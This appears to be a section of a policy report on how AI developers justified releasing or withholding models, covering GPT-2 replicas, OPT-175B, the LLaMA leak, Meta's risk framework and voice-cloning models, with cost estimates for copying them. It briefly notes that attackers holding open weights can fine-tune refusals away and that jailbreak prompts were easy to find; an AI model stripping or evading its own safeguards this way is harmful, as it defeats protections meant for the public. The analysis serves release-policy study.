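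Two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling published a much better copy soon after OpenAI released the 774M model in August. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, valued the computing, which Google again provided for free, at about $50,000. The copy predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried. They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to replicate, and that many others could replicate it since two beginners had. They also argued that releasing the copy would help people build detectors.

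Their task was easier than it would have been in February because they adapted Grover's published code and kept most of its training settings. Leahy had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI and blamed his copy's weakness largely on differences in set-up and settings. The $50,000 is therefore the cost of making a copy after another team had worked out a suitable set-up and settings and published them.

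### CTRL and EleutherAI: no price given

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) justified releasing Salesforce's text generator of that name by arguing that openness and replicability are central to science, and that voluntary moratoriums by scientists have a poor record of controlling technologies with both good and bad uses. The cost of a copy was not part of their case. They also consulted the Partnership on AI, carried out an exercise in imagining future misuse, wrote a code of conduct with no legal force, and set up an email address where users could report what they were doing with the model.

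The exercise covered what could happen and deliberately did not estimate how likely it was. Salesforce did not publish the scenarios. Its paper *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* mentions influence on political decisions and false attribution in general terms, and argues that researchers need access to such models to guard against misuse.

CTRL's users can specify a style, a topic or the web address of an imaginary news story. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, an OpenAI report by Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), listed such control among the trends to monitor. Zellers had argued that propagandists need it and that GPT-2 offered less of it than Grover did. Salesforce therefore had reason to explain whether CTRL would be more useful to a propagandist than GPT-2, even though the two models were nearly the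 same size.

*Pretrained AI Models* (Varshney, Keskar and Socher, 2019), a companion paper from Salesforce, described training large models as out of reach for researchers at smaller institutions and for skilled enthusiasts. The Brown students seem to be a counterexample, but Google gave them their computing for free. A group that Google would not help, such as a criminal one, would have had to pay.

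EleutherAI, a volunteer research group that Leahy co-founded, applied the argument about copying to a much larger model. It was trying to build an open equivalent of GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had described in 2020. By July 2021 it had released GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. InfoQ (2021) reported that Leahy had published a justification in response to concerns about misuse.

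EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* gives no price, but it relies on the idea that copying is easy: if volunteers with donated computing could build such a model, almost anyone could. EleutherAI made three further points:

- More than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 happened when OpenAI published the paper, because the paper showed how simple such a model was to build.
- The most dangerous 1% of actors probably cause more than 99% of the harm, and nobody can keep the technology from them.
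- Important safety research needs direct access to large models, which researchers with little money could not otherwise get.

EleutherAI offered no calculation for either percentage. It also said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. This limit is consistent with its main argument, which applies only when others already have a similar model or soon will.

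### How to estimate the cost

An estimate starts with the amount of computation in the training run. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust its parameters. This gives three formulas:

- Training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
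- Chip-hours = training computation ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)
- Computing cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

For GPT-2 in 2019, the calculation runs as follows.

1. The full model has 1.5 billion parameters.
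2. OpenAI withheld its training code, so the number of tokens has to come from elsewhere. Zellers and colleagues trained Grover-Mega for 800,000 steps, each on 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, which makes about 419 billion tokens.
3. Six times 1.5 billion times 419 billion is about 3.8 × 10²¹ operations.
4. A TPU v3 core has a peak speed of about 61 trillion operations per second. At an assumed utilisation of 30%, the run takes about 57,000 core-hours.
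5. At Grover's price of $0.30 per core-hour, the computing costs about $17,000.

Step 2 is the weakest. GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text contain roughly 10 billion tokens, so a run of this length would go through the whole dataset about 40 times. OpenAI may well have stopped training sooner.

The result can be compared with what developers reported.

| Project | Cores and time | Core-hours | Value at $0.30 | Cost the developers gave |
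|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover-Mega | 256 for two weeks | 86,000 | $25,800 | $25,000, plus $10,000 for data |
| Leahy's copy | 512 for about a week | 86,000 | $25,800 | €600 to €800 in personal spending |
| CTRL | 256 for about two weeks | 86,000 | $25,800 | None |
| OpenGPT-2 | Not given | Unknown | Unknown | About $50,000 |

Training Grover took 50% more core-hours than the calculation predicts, which implies that utilisation was about 20%, not 30%. Errors of this size are normal for such estimates and rarely change a release decision.

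Leahy's project used about as much computing as Grover, but its stated cost is tiny because Google lent the machines. OpenGPT-2 used nearly the same settings as Grover, but its stated cost is twice as high, and the post doesn't explain why. The students may have assumed a higher hourly price or trained less efficiently. A release record should therefore state the chip-hours and hourly price as well as the total cost, so that later readers can update the figure.

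The full cost of a copy also includes data, failed runs and skilled labour. The following assumptions are rough but reasonable for 2019:

- $25,800 for the successful run
- $10,000 for data, as Zellers and colleagues reported
- $25,800 for one failed run of full length, such as Leahy's
- $20,000 for 400 hours of work at $50 an hour, twice the time Leahy spent on the weak copy

The total is about $82,000, more than double the figure in Zellers's essay. A company or government could easily afford that, but most individuals could not.

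The same method helps assess EleutherAI's argument. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which takes about 83 times as much computation as the GPT-2 example. At Grover's price and utilisation, the final training run alone would cost about $2.2 million. EleutherAI's volunteers had built a model about a thirtieth the size of GPT-3, so their success was weak evidence that almost anyone could build GPT-3.

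### What the same training costs now

The best-known recent figure for retraining GPT-2 is $20, but it applies only to the smallest model. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes a run on eight Nvidia A100 chips with 10 billion tokens. A few days later, in *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) wrote that about $20 would train a "GPT-2 class" model. A reader could easily take that to mean the 1.5-billion-parameter version that OpenAI had withheld. At the same cost per operation, the 419-billion-token run for the full model would cost about $10,000.

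Hobbyists have since repeated the small run on newer hardware. For *Reproducing GPT2 125M*, suzyahyah (2025) chose the cloud company Runpod partly for its low prices and rented second-tier chips there. In *GPT-2 124M Reproduction*, a hobbyist reports training the model on 10 billion tokens in about seven hours with two RTX 5090s, graphics cards that went on sale in 2025. Assuming each card rents for $0.80 an hour, that run costs about $11.

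Scaled up to the full model, the 419-billion-token run would take about 7,100 card-hours and cost $5,700. Someone copying GPT-2 today would probably use less text, but of better quality. With 30 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter, the run would take about 510 card-hours and cost $400. Both estimates hold only if the large model trains as efficiently as the small one, which is optimistic on cards with limited memory.

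The computing cost of one successful run has therefore fallen from about $26,000 in 2019 to between $400 and $6,000. Both cheaper chips and better software can lower costs. InfoQ reports that GPT-J was 125% more efficient to train than an earlier EleutherAI model. The hobbyist also used a free, ready-made dataset, which removes most of the $10,000 that Zellers and colleagues spent on data. A week of skilled work at $50 an hour costs $2,000, so labour may now be the largest expense.

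### Cheaper routes and slower ones

Few people who want GPT-2's abilities today would retrain it, because they can download a much better model for free and fine-tune it for their purpose. Fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, the length of several hundred novels, takes about one four-thousandth of the computation of the 419-billion-token run and would cost less than $3 at Willison's 2024 price. Varshney and colleagues describe an even cheaper method, which keeps most of the model fixed and retrains only the last few layers.

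Another way to copy a model is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Whoever does this pays for the outputs and a fairly short training run, and gets a model that imitates the abilities shown in those outputs. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can look for customers who collect outputs in bulk and block their access.

A release record should therefore give the reproduction cost as the price of the cheapest way to get the same capability, which may not involve repeating the original training. The entry also needs a date, since a new open model can make the estimate obsolete in a day.

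A developer cannot tell from the price how long a copy will take. With only two graphics cards, the $400 run above lasts 11 days and the $5,700 run about five months. Gokaslan and colleagues noted in 2019 that slower methods cost considerably less. A copier may also need time to find chips, collect data and discover the right settings, which Leahy lacked despite having the hardware.

The delay also varies from one group to another, so a record that gives one figure for everybody will mislead its readers. Shevlane estimated a delay of four to seven months for malicious actors who wanted a model like GPT-2. For GPT-3, EleutherAI cited an OpenAI estimate of a lead of about six months at best, and by mid-2021 it could name several well-funded organisations that were acquiring similar capabilities. The delay for GPT-3 was perhaps a year for a large company, but more than two years for someone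 who had to wait for developers to openly publish a similar model.

### "Others will copy it anyway"

Gokaslan and colleagues argued, as did EleutherAI, that withholding a model is pointless when others can build it. They expected dangerous groups to pay for their own copy, while researchers who might have studied the model or built a detector would have no access to it. EleutherAI compared the practice to security theatre because companies could claim credit for safety while giving up little. The argument is strongest for well-funded attackers and models whose methods are already public.

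The argument is weaker for spam, harassment and small-scale fraud, which people with little money or skill can carry out. Many of them would never spend $82,000, or even $3,000, on training a model. EleutherAI answered that the most dangerous 1% cause nearly all the damage. That may be true of state propaganda but is much less plausible for harassment. A developer that relies on this argument should say which misuse it means and who would carry it out.

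People who can copy a model may still choose not to publish the copy. The groups that had told OpenAI about their copies by August 2019 had not released full-size versions, and Leahy held back his copy despite believing its flaws were easy to fix. A low copying cost makes it more likely that somebody will publish, but the original developer can sometimes persuade people to wait.

Those choices also affect each other. Gokaslan and colleagues used Grover's code to make OpenGPT-2. The Grover team then cited other groups' releases when it released Grover-Mega publicly, and OpenAI mentioned such releases in its November post. Each group could truthfully say that similar models were available or easy to build, partly because of what the others had done. The "boiling frog" problem can therefore arise across several developers as well as within one staged release.

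A delay is useful only if defenders use the time. OpenAI and the Grover team both gave selected researchers early access for that purpose. The harm may also come much later than the developer expects. Willison quotes Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2, comparing AI risks to financial markets, where an investor can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. If serious misuse was years away, a delay of a few months could not prevent it, although research done in those months might still help.

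## OPT-175B and LLaMA: research-only access, a public training log and a leak

OPT-175B is a language model that Meta announced in May 2022 as a near-equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-3, with the same 175 billion parameters. Meta gave the weights only to approved researchers, but it published an unusually full account of the training, including the engineers' working log. In February 2023 it offered a successor, LLaMA, on almost the same terms, and within about a week someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. Later that year Meta began releasing its main models openly. In 2025 it adopted a written policy on when it would not release a model openly, and it rewrote the policy in 2026.

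### What Meta published with OPT-175B

Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) give their reasons for the release in a separate section of *OPT*. They argue that researchers cannot properly study a large model's harms without its weights, and that few can afford to train one. They also argue that sharing OPT-175B would save others from using energy to repeat the training run, which they estimate caused 75 tons of carbon emissions, compared with about 500 for GPT-3.

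The Grover team and EleutherAI had argued for publishing because copying a model was cheap, whereas Meta argued for it partly because copying was expensive. Both arguments can be sound, since a high price keeps out both researchers and misusers, but a release record has to make clear which group the developer has in mind.

Meta let anyone download the smaller versions, up to 66 billion parameters. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry had to apply for access to the largest. *GPT-Free*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, adds that the terms excluded military researchers and people who work with biometric or surveillance data. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why Meta screened users of the 175-billion-parameter model but not the 66-billion-parameter one.

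Meta gave two reasons for OPT-175B's non-commercial licence. Its announcement, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), said the licence was meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". The paper said it was meant to let researchers measure the model's limitations before companies built products on it. The paper's reason fits the licence better. A ban on commercial use can stop a company from selling a chatbot, but a propagandist or harasser has nothing to sell and would ignore the licence anyway, so the only obstacle to them was the screening of applicants.

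The safety tests covered bias, toxic language and unsafe replies in conversation. OPT-175B produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 and scored slightly worse on a test of stereotypes (69.5 against GPT-3's 67.2, where lower is better). Zhang and colleagues warned that adversarial prompts were "trivial to find". They did not mitigate these problems because they wanted a faithful replica of GPT-3, and they judged that the technology was not ready for commercial use. They did not test how much the model would help someone write phishing messages or disinformation, the uses OpenAI had worried about with GPT-2.

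The model card follows the template by Mitchell and colleagues and lists real-world deployment as out of scope. The template doesn't cover the reasons for releasing a model, so the card refers readers to the paper for them. Any developer could easily do the same.

By late July 2022, more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had asked for OPT-175B, and Meta had approved 668 organisations in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industry laboratories (Meta, 2022). Staff checked each form by hand. They gave priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, had an email address at a university or industry laboratory, and described their research plans in detail. Each approved applicant received a download link. The checks could reasonably establish that someone was a researcher, but they revealed little about whether that person's laboratory would keep the files safe.

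### What the logbook shows about cost

The 114-page logbook records what a forum post, *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, calls "months of around the clock work for 9 people". The engineers wrote down what broke, what they changed and why. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes, says they recorded the intent behind each experiment as well as its numbers, to give later decisions context. The course notes also describe a full-scale run that the team abandoned after monitoring showed serious problems.

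Zhang and colleagues summarise the troubles of the main run:

- Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and probably more than 70 automatic ones, in two months.
- The team swapped out more than 100 machines. At eight chips per machine, a common arrangement, the whole run used only 124 at a time.
- The model's prediction error sometimes shot up instead of falling. The engineers then went back to an earlier saved copy and continued with a lower learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the weights smaller.
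- They tried a simpler training algorithm, found that progress stalled, and switched back.

The final compute figure doesn't include the time when training was stopped. *OPT-175B*, an online technical note, gives the total as 4.3 × 10²³ operations. That is about 34 days of work at the speed Meta reported, 147 trillion operations per second on each of 992 Nvidia A100 chips. But the run lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, which is 63 days counting both dates, although one of the engineers gave its length as 56 days. The note estimates that the job was running for between 51.7% and 58.9% of the time. Using 992 chips in the calculation gives a slightly higher share, 54% to 61%.

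Someone renting the chips would pay for the idle days too. The table assumes $2 per chip-hour.

| What the estimate includes | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Only the computation in the finished run | 813,000 | $1.6 million |
| 992 chips for 56 days | 1,333,000 | $2.7 million |
| 992 chips for 63 days | 1,500,000 | $3.0 million |

A reader who relied on the compute figure alone would therefore underestimate the rental bill by 40% or more. Nine engineers for three months, at an assumed $300,000 a year each, add nearly $700,000. The project also included preliminary experiments and the smaller models. Zhang and colleagues estimated the project's total carbon emissions at roughly twice the headline figure. An idle chip uses less electricity than a busy one but costs just as much to rent, so the total in dollars may have been more than twice the headline figure. Meta noted in the announcement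 that for some models the experiments take ten times as much computing as the final run.

The logbook also suggests that reproducing OPT-175B would have taken skill as well as money. A group with $3 million but no experience of training at this scale might not have finished, because Meta's team had to diagnose failures that no earlier paper had described in detail. But Meta made the next attempt easier by publishing its fixes and training code. A developer that withholds weights on safety grounds should consider that such a log both helps readers estimate the cost of reproduction and lowers it. Meta was already sharing the weights with hundreds of organisations, so the log probably made little difference to misuse of OPT-175B. *ML Engineering* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024) lists similar logs for BLOOM and GLM-130B, two models of comparable size.

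### LLaMA: the gate fails in a week

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. In almost the same words as its OPT announcement, Meta said it was restricting access through a non-commercial research licence to maintain integrity and prevent misuse. It would consider applications case by case, from the same kinds of institution as for OPT.

Meta trained the LLaMA models on far more text for their size than OPT-175B, and reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests and could run on a single chip, where OPT-175B had needed sixteen. This helped researchers without much hardware, as Meta pointed out, but it also meant that a stolen copy would be useful to far more people. Meta kept the same application form for LLaMA, even though the hardware requirement that had also limited who could use OPT-175B was mostly gone.

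On 3 March an anonymous user posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but could not recall files that people were already sharing. It acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process and said it still thought the release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Within days a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop. Stanford researchers spent less than $600 fine-tuning that version to follow instructions, using text generated by one of OpenAI's models.

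The leak made several parts of LLaMA's release record obsolete. The access terms no longer described who had the model. The licence still bound approved researchers, but Meta had no practical way to enforce it against anonymous downloaders. Any judgement of misuse risk that assumed a limited group of vetted users was now wrong, and so was any estimate of reproduction cost. Meta had reported about one million chip-hours for the largest version, or $2 million at the price used above, but after the leak anyone could download a copy for free. Other developers could now count LLaMA among the models already public, which changed their release records as well.

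The test results, the description of the training data and the warning against using the model in products without further checks were all still accurate after the leak. They had become more important, because many people who now had the model had never agreed to any conditions.

### The senators' questions

In June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the US Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They asked how Meta had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its policies now that anyone could get the model. They argued that Meta had protected the weights so lightly that it should have expected them to spread. As an example of the danger, they said LLaMA would write a message pretending to be someone's son and asking for money,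 which ChatGPT refused to do.

That example is weak evidence of added risk, since a fraudster can write such a message unaided. The questions were better, because a good release record would have answered the first two on the day of release, and the third is the one to ask after any leak. Meta does not appear to have published a reply, though it may have answered privately, so outsiders still cannot tell whether anyone at Meta estimated the chance of a leak before approving the release.

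### Why Meta opened Llama 2 and its successors

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter. Anyone who accepted the licence could download it and use it commercially, except companies with more than 700 million monthly users. An acceptable use policy listed forbidden purposes.

For OPT-175B and LLaMA, Meta had argued that researchers needed access and that giving access only to researchers would prevent misuse. For Llama 2, it argued instead that wide access improved safety, because many developers could test the model and find its flaws, and that start-ups and other businesses would benefit too. Meta also mentioned more than 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA, far too many to check as it had checked the forms for OPT-175B. It did not list the leak among its reasons, though the leak had shown that restricting access did little to control who got the model.

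The testing was more thorough this time. More than 350 people red-teamed the model, meaning they attacked it to find its failures, in areas including criminal planning and cyberattacks. Meta held back a 34-billion-parameter version because it had not had enough time to red-team it. This reason was specific and checkable, and more useful to an outsider than a general statement about responsibility.

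When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Zuckerberg published an essay that was more open about the company's own interests. Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed technology, and since it did not sell access to models, giving them away cost it little revenue. He proposed assessing the risk of misuse by comparing a model with what people could quickly find through a search engine. He also argued that large institutions with more computing power could keep small-scale attackers in check, and that hostile states would probably steal closed models anyway.

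The comparison with a search engine is a form of marginal-risk reasoning and can be tested. The argument about theft applies to states with capable spies, but doesn't help decide whether a model is safe to give to amateurs. The argument about defenders holds only if they act faster than attackers, which varies with the kind of harm. By July 2025 Zuckerberg was more cautious, writing that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open.

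### The framework of 2025 and its 2026 revision

Meta first published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. The current version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is dated 7 April 2026. In both, Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of biological weapons, and works out threat scenarios that could lead to them. It then tests whether a model has the abilities that each scenario requires. Before testing any model, Meta applies a marginal-risk test, counting an outcome only if nobody could bring it about at the same scale or cost without general-purpose AI.

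The results place the model at one of three levels.

| Level | Meaning in 2026 | Action in 2025 | Action in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Developing the model further could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or deploying it could uniquely enable one and nothing can mitigate that | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Deploying the model could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
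| Moderate or lower | The model could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Release | Deploy |

To set a model's cybersecurity level, Meta starts with simple hacking puzzles and gives the model ten attempts at each. A model that solves fewer than 75% in every category is rated "moderate or lower". One that solves 75% or more in any category is provisionally rated "high", and Meta will not deploy it until it has completed harder tests, such as breaking into a realistic company network without setting off alarms.

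The labels in the last two columns suggest that Meta loosened its policy, and in one respect it did. In the earlier version, Meta promised to "stop development" of a model that reached the critical level if it could not mitigate the risk. Meta removed those words from the corresponding sentence in the 2026 version. It still says it will continue developing such a model only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower, so a model it cannot make safe should remain on hold. But Meta itself decides whether it has met that condition, which makes the condition harder for outsiders to check than a promise to stop.

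In another respect, the policy became stricter. The main standard used to be whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which Meta defines as being an essential controlling factor. Now the model only has to "substantially contribute", or be a material factor, so more models should reach the upper levels.

Whether a high-risk model's weights can be released openly depends largely on what counts as a mitigation. Meta's main safeguards against biological misuse are refusals, either trained into the model or added by filters around it. As an example of an acceptable result, Meta gives a model that refuses or answers safely on at least 80% of dangerous questions, and on at least 40% when the questioner uses typical tricks to get around the refusals. Meta recognises that attackers with the weights can train these refusals away, and commits to worst-case fine-tuning in the dangerous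 subjects before it releases a model's weights. Applied strictly, these rules would prevent the open release of nearly every high-risk model, because few known safeguards survive determined retraining. Meta's framework does not draw that conclusion, and leaves executives to judge whether the mitigations are robust enough.

The most important change for release records is Meta's promise to publish a "preparedness report" with each frontier model. The report will contain the risk assessment, test results, mitigations and rationale for deployment in each area of risk. Where Meta removes information, it will explain why as far as it safely can. It will also update a report when circumstances materially change the assessment, such as a move from closed to open release. A leak like LLaMA's would presumably require an update too. Meta says it weighs benefits as well as risks, but like Kapoor and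 colleagues, it offers no method for comparing them.

### Muse Glimmer, 2026

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the new framework together with a safety report on Muse Spark, a model whose weights Meta did not release. In August Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark and small enough to run on a good home computer. It was Meta's first open model in more than a year, according to SiliconANGLE. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta promised to release the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.

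Meta explains in its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, that Glimmer is not "Frontier AI" under the framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta still assessed it as a precaution and rated it "moderate or lower" for chemical and biological risk, cybersecurity and loss of control (AI systems escaping human direction).

Only the chemical and biological rating is based on reported tests of Glimmer itself. On six tests of scientific knowledge and laboratory problem-solving, Glimmer scored below Google's open Gemma4-31B on four and above it on two. Its clearest lead was 80.2% to 75.8%, on questions about laboratory protocols. Kimi K3, a larger open model, scored higher than Glimmer on all six. Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to "materially enable new threats". Meta also tested Glimmer on the obstacles that hold back real attackers, but reported only the resulting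 rating for those tests.

The comparison supports Meta's conclusion reasonably well. Someone with one consumer graphics card could run Glimmer or Gemma but probably not Kimi K3, so Gemma is the better baseline for an amateur. Glimmer's advantage over Gemma is small and limited to some tests.

The other two ratings are inferred from those of Muse Spark 1.0, which had received the same ratings and is broadly stronger than Glimmer. Verdict repeats Meta's statement that it assessed Glimmer for open-weight release in all relevant categories. But Muse Spark was a closed model when it was assessed, and Meta's framework sets stricter tests for open models, including fine-tuning that it does not require for closed ones. A rating for a closed model may therefore be too low for a weaker model that anyone can retrain. Meta does not report in the card whether it retrained Glimmer to look for dangerous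 abilities.

The definition of "Frontier AI" has a similar weakness. A developer that keeps its best model closed can distil it into a smaller one, which will usually fall outside the definition even if it is the most capable model whose weights the developer has published. In this case Meta did more than its rules required. A safer rule would require developers to compare an open release with other open models, as Meta did in its chemical and biological tests.

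People downloaded compressed copies of Glimmer from a single Hugging Face page 136,783 times in one month. Meta had approved 668 organisations for access to OPT-175B in its first twelve weeks of screening.

### Stanford's proposal for a review board

Two weeks after the OPT-175B announcement, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, objected to a situation in which each developer set its own release policy. At that time Meta shared weights with researchers, OpenAI offered an API, and Google had published only papers about its largest models. One developer acting alone could release something dangerous, they argued, and each was repeating mistakes that others had already made. They proposed a review board with members from universities, industry and civil society, which would work in five steps:

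1. A developer announces which models are available and what research it most wants.
2. A researcher submits a proposal of two or three pages, stating the goal, the type of access needed and a plan for managing risks.
3. At least three board members, one of them from the developer, review the proposal and can question the researcher.
4. The board recommends approval, rejection or deferral, and the developer makes the final decision.
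5. If the developer approves, it gives the researcher the access agreed.

The developer could overrule the board, but the wider community would know. That rule gives the board some influence without legal power, because a company that ignored its advice would have to defend itself in public. It would also have created a record of disagreement. Most release records include the decision and the arguments for it, but not who argued against it.

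The board would have judged requests for access one at a time, and Liang and colleagues expected general norms to emerge from many such cases. This might have worked for the few hundred organisations that received OPT-175B, but the board could not have handled 100,000 requests for LLaMA. It would also have had no say over a fully open release such as Llama 2.

A board would have had to consider what type of access each project needed, though it could not have guaranteed that no approved researcher would leak LLaMA either. Meta's form led to a download link. Liang and colleagues pointed out that a developer can let researchers work with the weights on machines it controls. Many of the projects could probably have gone ahead on Meta's machines, with some added expense and inconvenience, and far fewer copies would then have existed to leak.

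No such board appears to have begun work. Nine months after the proposal, Meta screened the applicants for LLaMA by itself. Under its 2026 framework, the company's chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk decide on deployment, and Meta does not commit to publishing other reviewers' objections. SiliconANGLE reports that, according to Zuckerberg, Meta's board of directors is taking on the power to define the company's safety criteria. That would give the board a check on the executives, but the decision would still be made within one company.

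## Voicebox, VALL-E 2 and VibeVoice: speech models withheld or withdrawn

Meta announced a speech generator called Voicebox in June 2023 but did not release its weights. The announcement came three months after the LLaMA leak and a month before Meta released the weights of Llama 2. Microsoft withheld its own speech generator, VALL-E 2, in 2024. In August 2025 it published the weights of another, VibeVoice, but withdrew the largest version within two weeks. All three models can imitate a person's voice from a short recording, so the two companies faced much the same misuse risk each time, and they explained their decisions in a few sentences.

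### Voicebox: a refusal and a detector

Voicebox generates the missing part of a speech recording in the same voice, given the rest of the recording and a full transcript. It can therefore replace a few words in a genuine recording. It can also read out a new text in someone's voice from a two-second sample, by treating the new text as one long gap in the recording.

Meta announced in *Introducing Voicebox* (2023), a post on its research blog, that it was not making the model or code public "at this time" because of "the potential risks of misuse". It did not name a misuse, a condition for later release or a date for reconsidering. The Independent noted that Meta had not identified specific harms, and suggested some itself, including scam calls in a copied voice. Meta mentioned neither the risk nor the decision in a second post, written for general readers and also titled *Introducing Voicebox*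 (2023).

*Voicebox* (Le, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) reports the only safety evidence Meta offered, a detector trained to tell real speech from the model's output. The detector made no mistakes in its first test, but it was probably recognising traces of the vocoder, a separate program that turns Voicebox's output into sound. It could just as easily pick out real recordings that had gone through the vocoder. When Le and colleagues put the real recordings through the vocoder as well, accuracy fell to 91% for clips in which Voicebox had generated 90% of the speech, and to 70% for clips in which it had generated 30%. In the 30% case, the detector missed about a third of the altered clips and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the real ones.

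Le and colleagues attributed the drop partly to a crude scoring method, which averaged over a whole clip even when most of it was genuine. But the harder test is more relevant to misuse, since a forger might use a different vocoder, and changing a few words of a real speech is an obvious way to fake a politician's statement. Meta called the detector "highly effective" in its announcement and did not mention the lower figures. It also did not explain why it was still withholding the model if detection worked so well.

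Meta withheld the weights and code but published most of the recipe. The paper gives the model's size (330 million parameters), the training data (60,000 hours of English audiobooks), the number of training steps and the main settings. That is enough to estimate the cost of a copy with the method used above for GPT-2, counting frames of audio (100 per second) instead of tokens:

- 500,000 steps of 240,000 frames each make 120 billion frames.
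- Six times 330 million times 120 billion is about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, a sixteenth of the GPT-2 example.
- An Nvidia A100 with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, at 30% utilisation, would need about 700 hours.
- At $2 an hour, the computing costs about $1,400.

This leaves out the vocoder, failed runs, the work of transcribing the audiobooks, and the engineers, who would cost far more than the chips. Even so, anyone copying the model mainly needed skill and time. Le and colleagues had themselves rebuilt Microsoft's earlier model, VALL-E, to measure its speed, but they left VALL-E out of their listening tests because the original was unavailable.

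### VALL-E 2: "no plans"

Microsoft's researchers reported in *VALL-E 2* (2024) that the model had reached human parity on two standard collections of recordings, meaning that its output scored better than genuine recordings on accuracy, naturalness and similarity to the speaker.

Microsoft recorded the decision in an ethics statement on the project's web page, *VALL-E Family*. It named two misuses, fooling voice-identification systems and impersonating a specific speaker. It also said that a version for real-world use should include a procedure to confirm that the speaker approves and a detector for synthetic speech. The misuses and safeguards are both more specific than anything in Meta's announcement.

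Microsoft offered less evidence than Meta, reporting neither a detector nor a test against a voice-identification system. Its audio samples are the most useful material for judging the risk. Microsoft made them from recordings of three, five and ten seconds, so a listener can compare them to judge how much audio an impersonator would need. The Decoder's article *VALL-E 2* found the ten-second versions audibly better.

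Microsoft called VALL-E 2 "purely a research project" and said it had no current plans to put the model in a product or widen access. It discussed the risks separately. The Decoder reported that Microsoft was withholding the model because of the high risk of misuse, which is a natural inference but not a reason Microsoft explicitly gave. A decision without a stated reason is hard to revisit because nobody can tell which changes in circumstances would matter.

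Circumstances had changed by September 2026, when Google was offering text-to-speech models that clone a voice from 30 seconds of audio after a consent check (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them*). Microsoft had asked for two safeguards, one of which was a consent check. At the end of July 2026, Microsoft's statement still had its original wording, including "currently".

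Like the Voicebox paper, the published VALL-E 2 paper makes the model easier to copy. It describes two improvements on VALL-E, one that stops the model from getting stuck repeating itself and one that shortens the sequences it has to process. The Decoder adds that training requires only recordings and their transcripts, without time codes. Voicebox needed a separate program to match each sound to its place in the recording.

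### VibeVoice: released, then withdrawn

Microsoft released VibeVoice on 25 August 2025, according to the project's public code repository (*VibeVoice*, 2025). The model turns a script into a conversation of up to 90 minutes between as many as four speakers. Microsoft published it in two sizes, which it called 1.5B and 7B (or Large), under the MIT licence.

The model card survives in third-party copies such as *VibeVoice*. In it Microsoft limited the model to research and ruled out several uses:

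- imitating a real person without explicit, recorded consent, for example for ransom, social engineering or getting past voice authentication
- passing off audio as a genuine recording of real people or events
- live voice conversion on telephone or video calls

This is a better list of misuses than Meta or Microsoft had given for the withheld models. Its legal force is doubtful, though, because the MIT licence lets people use software for almost anything.

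Microsoft listed three safeguards: an audible disclaimer in every audio file, an inaudible watermark, and logs of requests to the model, with quarterly statistics on abuse. Anyone with an audio editor can cut out a spoken disclaimer, and the logs cannot cover people who run the model on their own computers. The watermark might survive, but Microsoft's card does not explain how it works or how hard it is to remove. The uploader of one copy, *vibevoice-models*, asserts that all three safeguards are built into the weights, which cannot be true of the request logs.

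Fourteen months earlier, Microsoft had written that a real-world version of VALL-E 2 should include a way to confirm the speaker's approval. With VibeVoice, it only told users that they needed consent. Anyone could download VibeVoice and clone a voice with it, which is the situation the earlier safeguard was meant for. Microsoft did not break a promise, since the earlier statement applied to a different model and it called VibeVoice a research release too, but if it had changed its mind about the risk, it did not record why.

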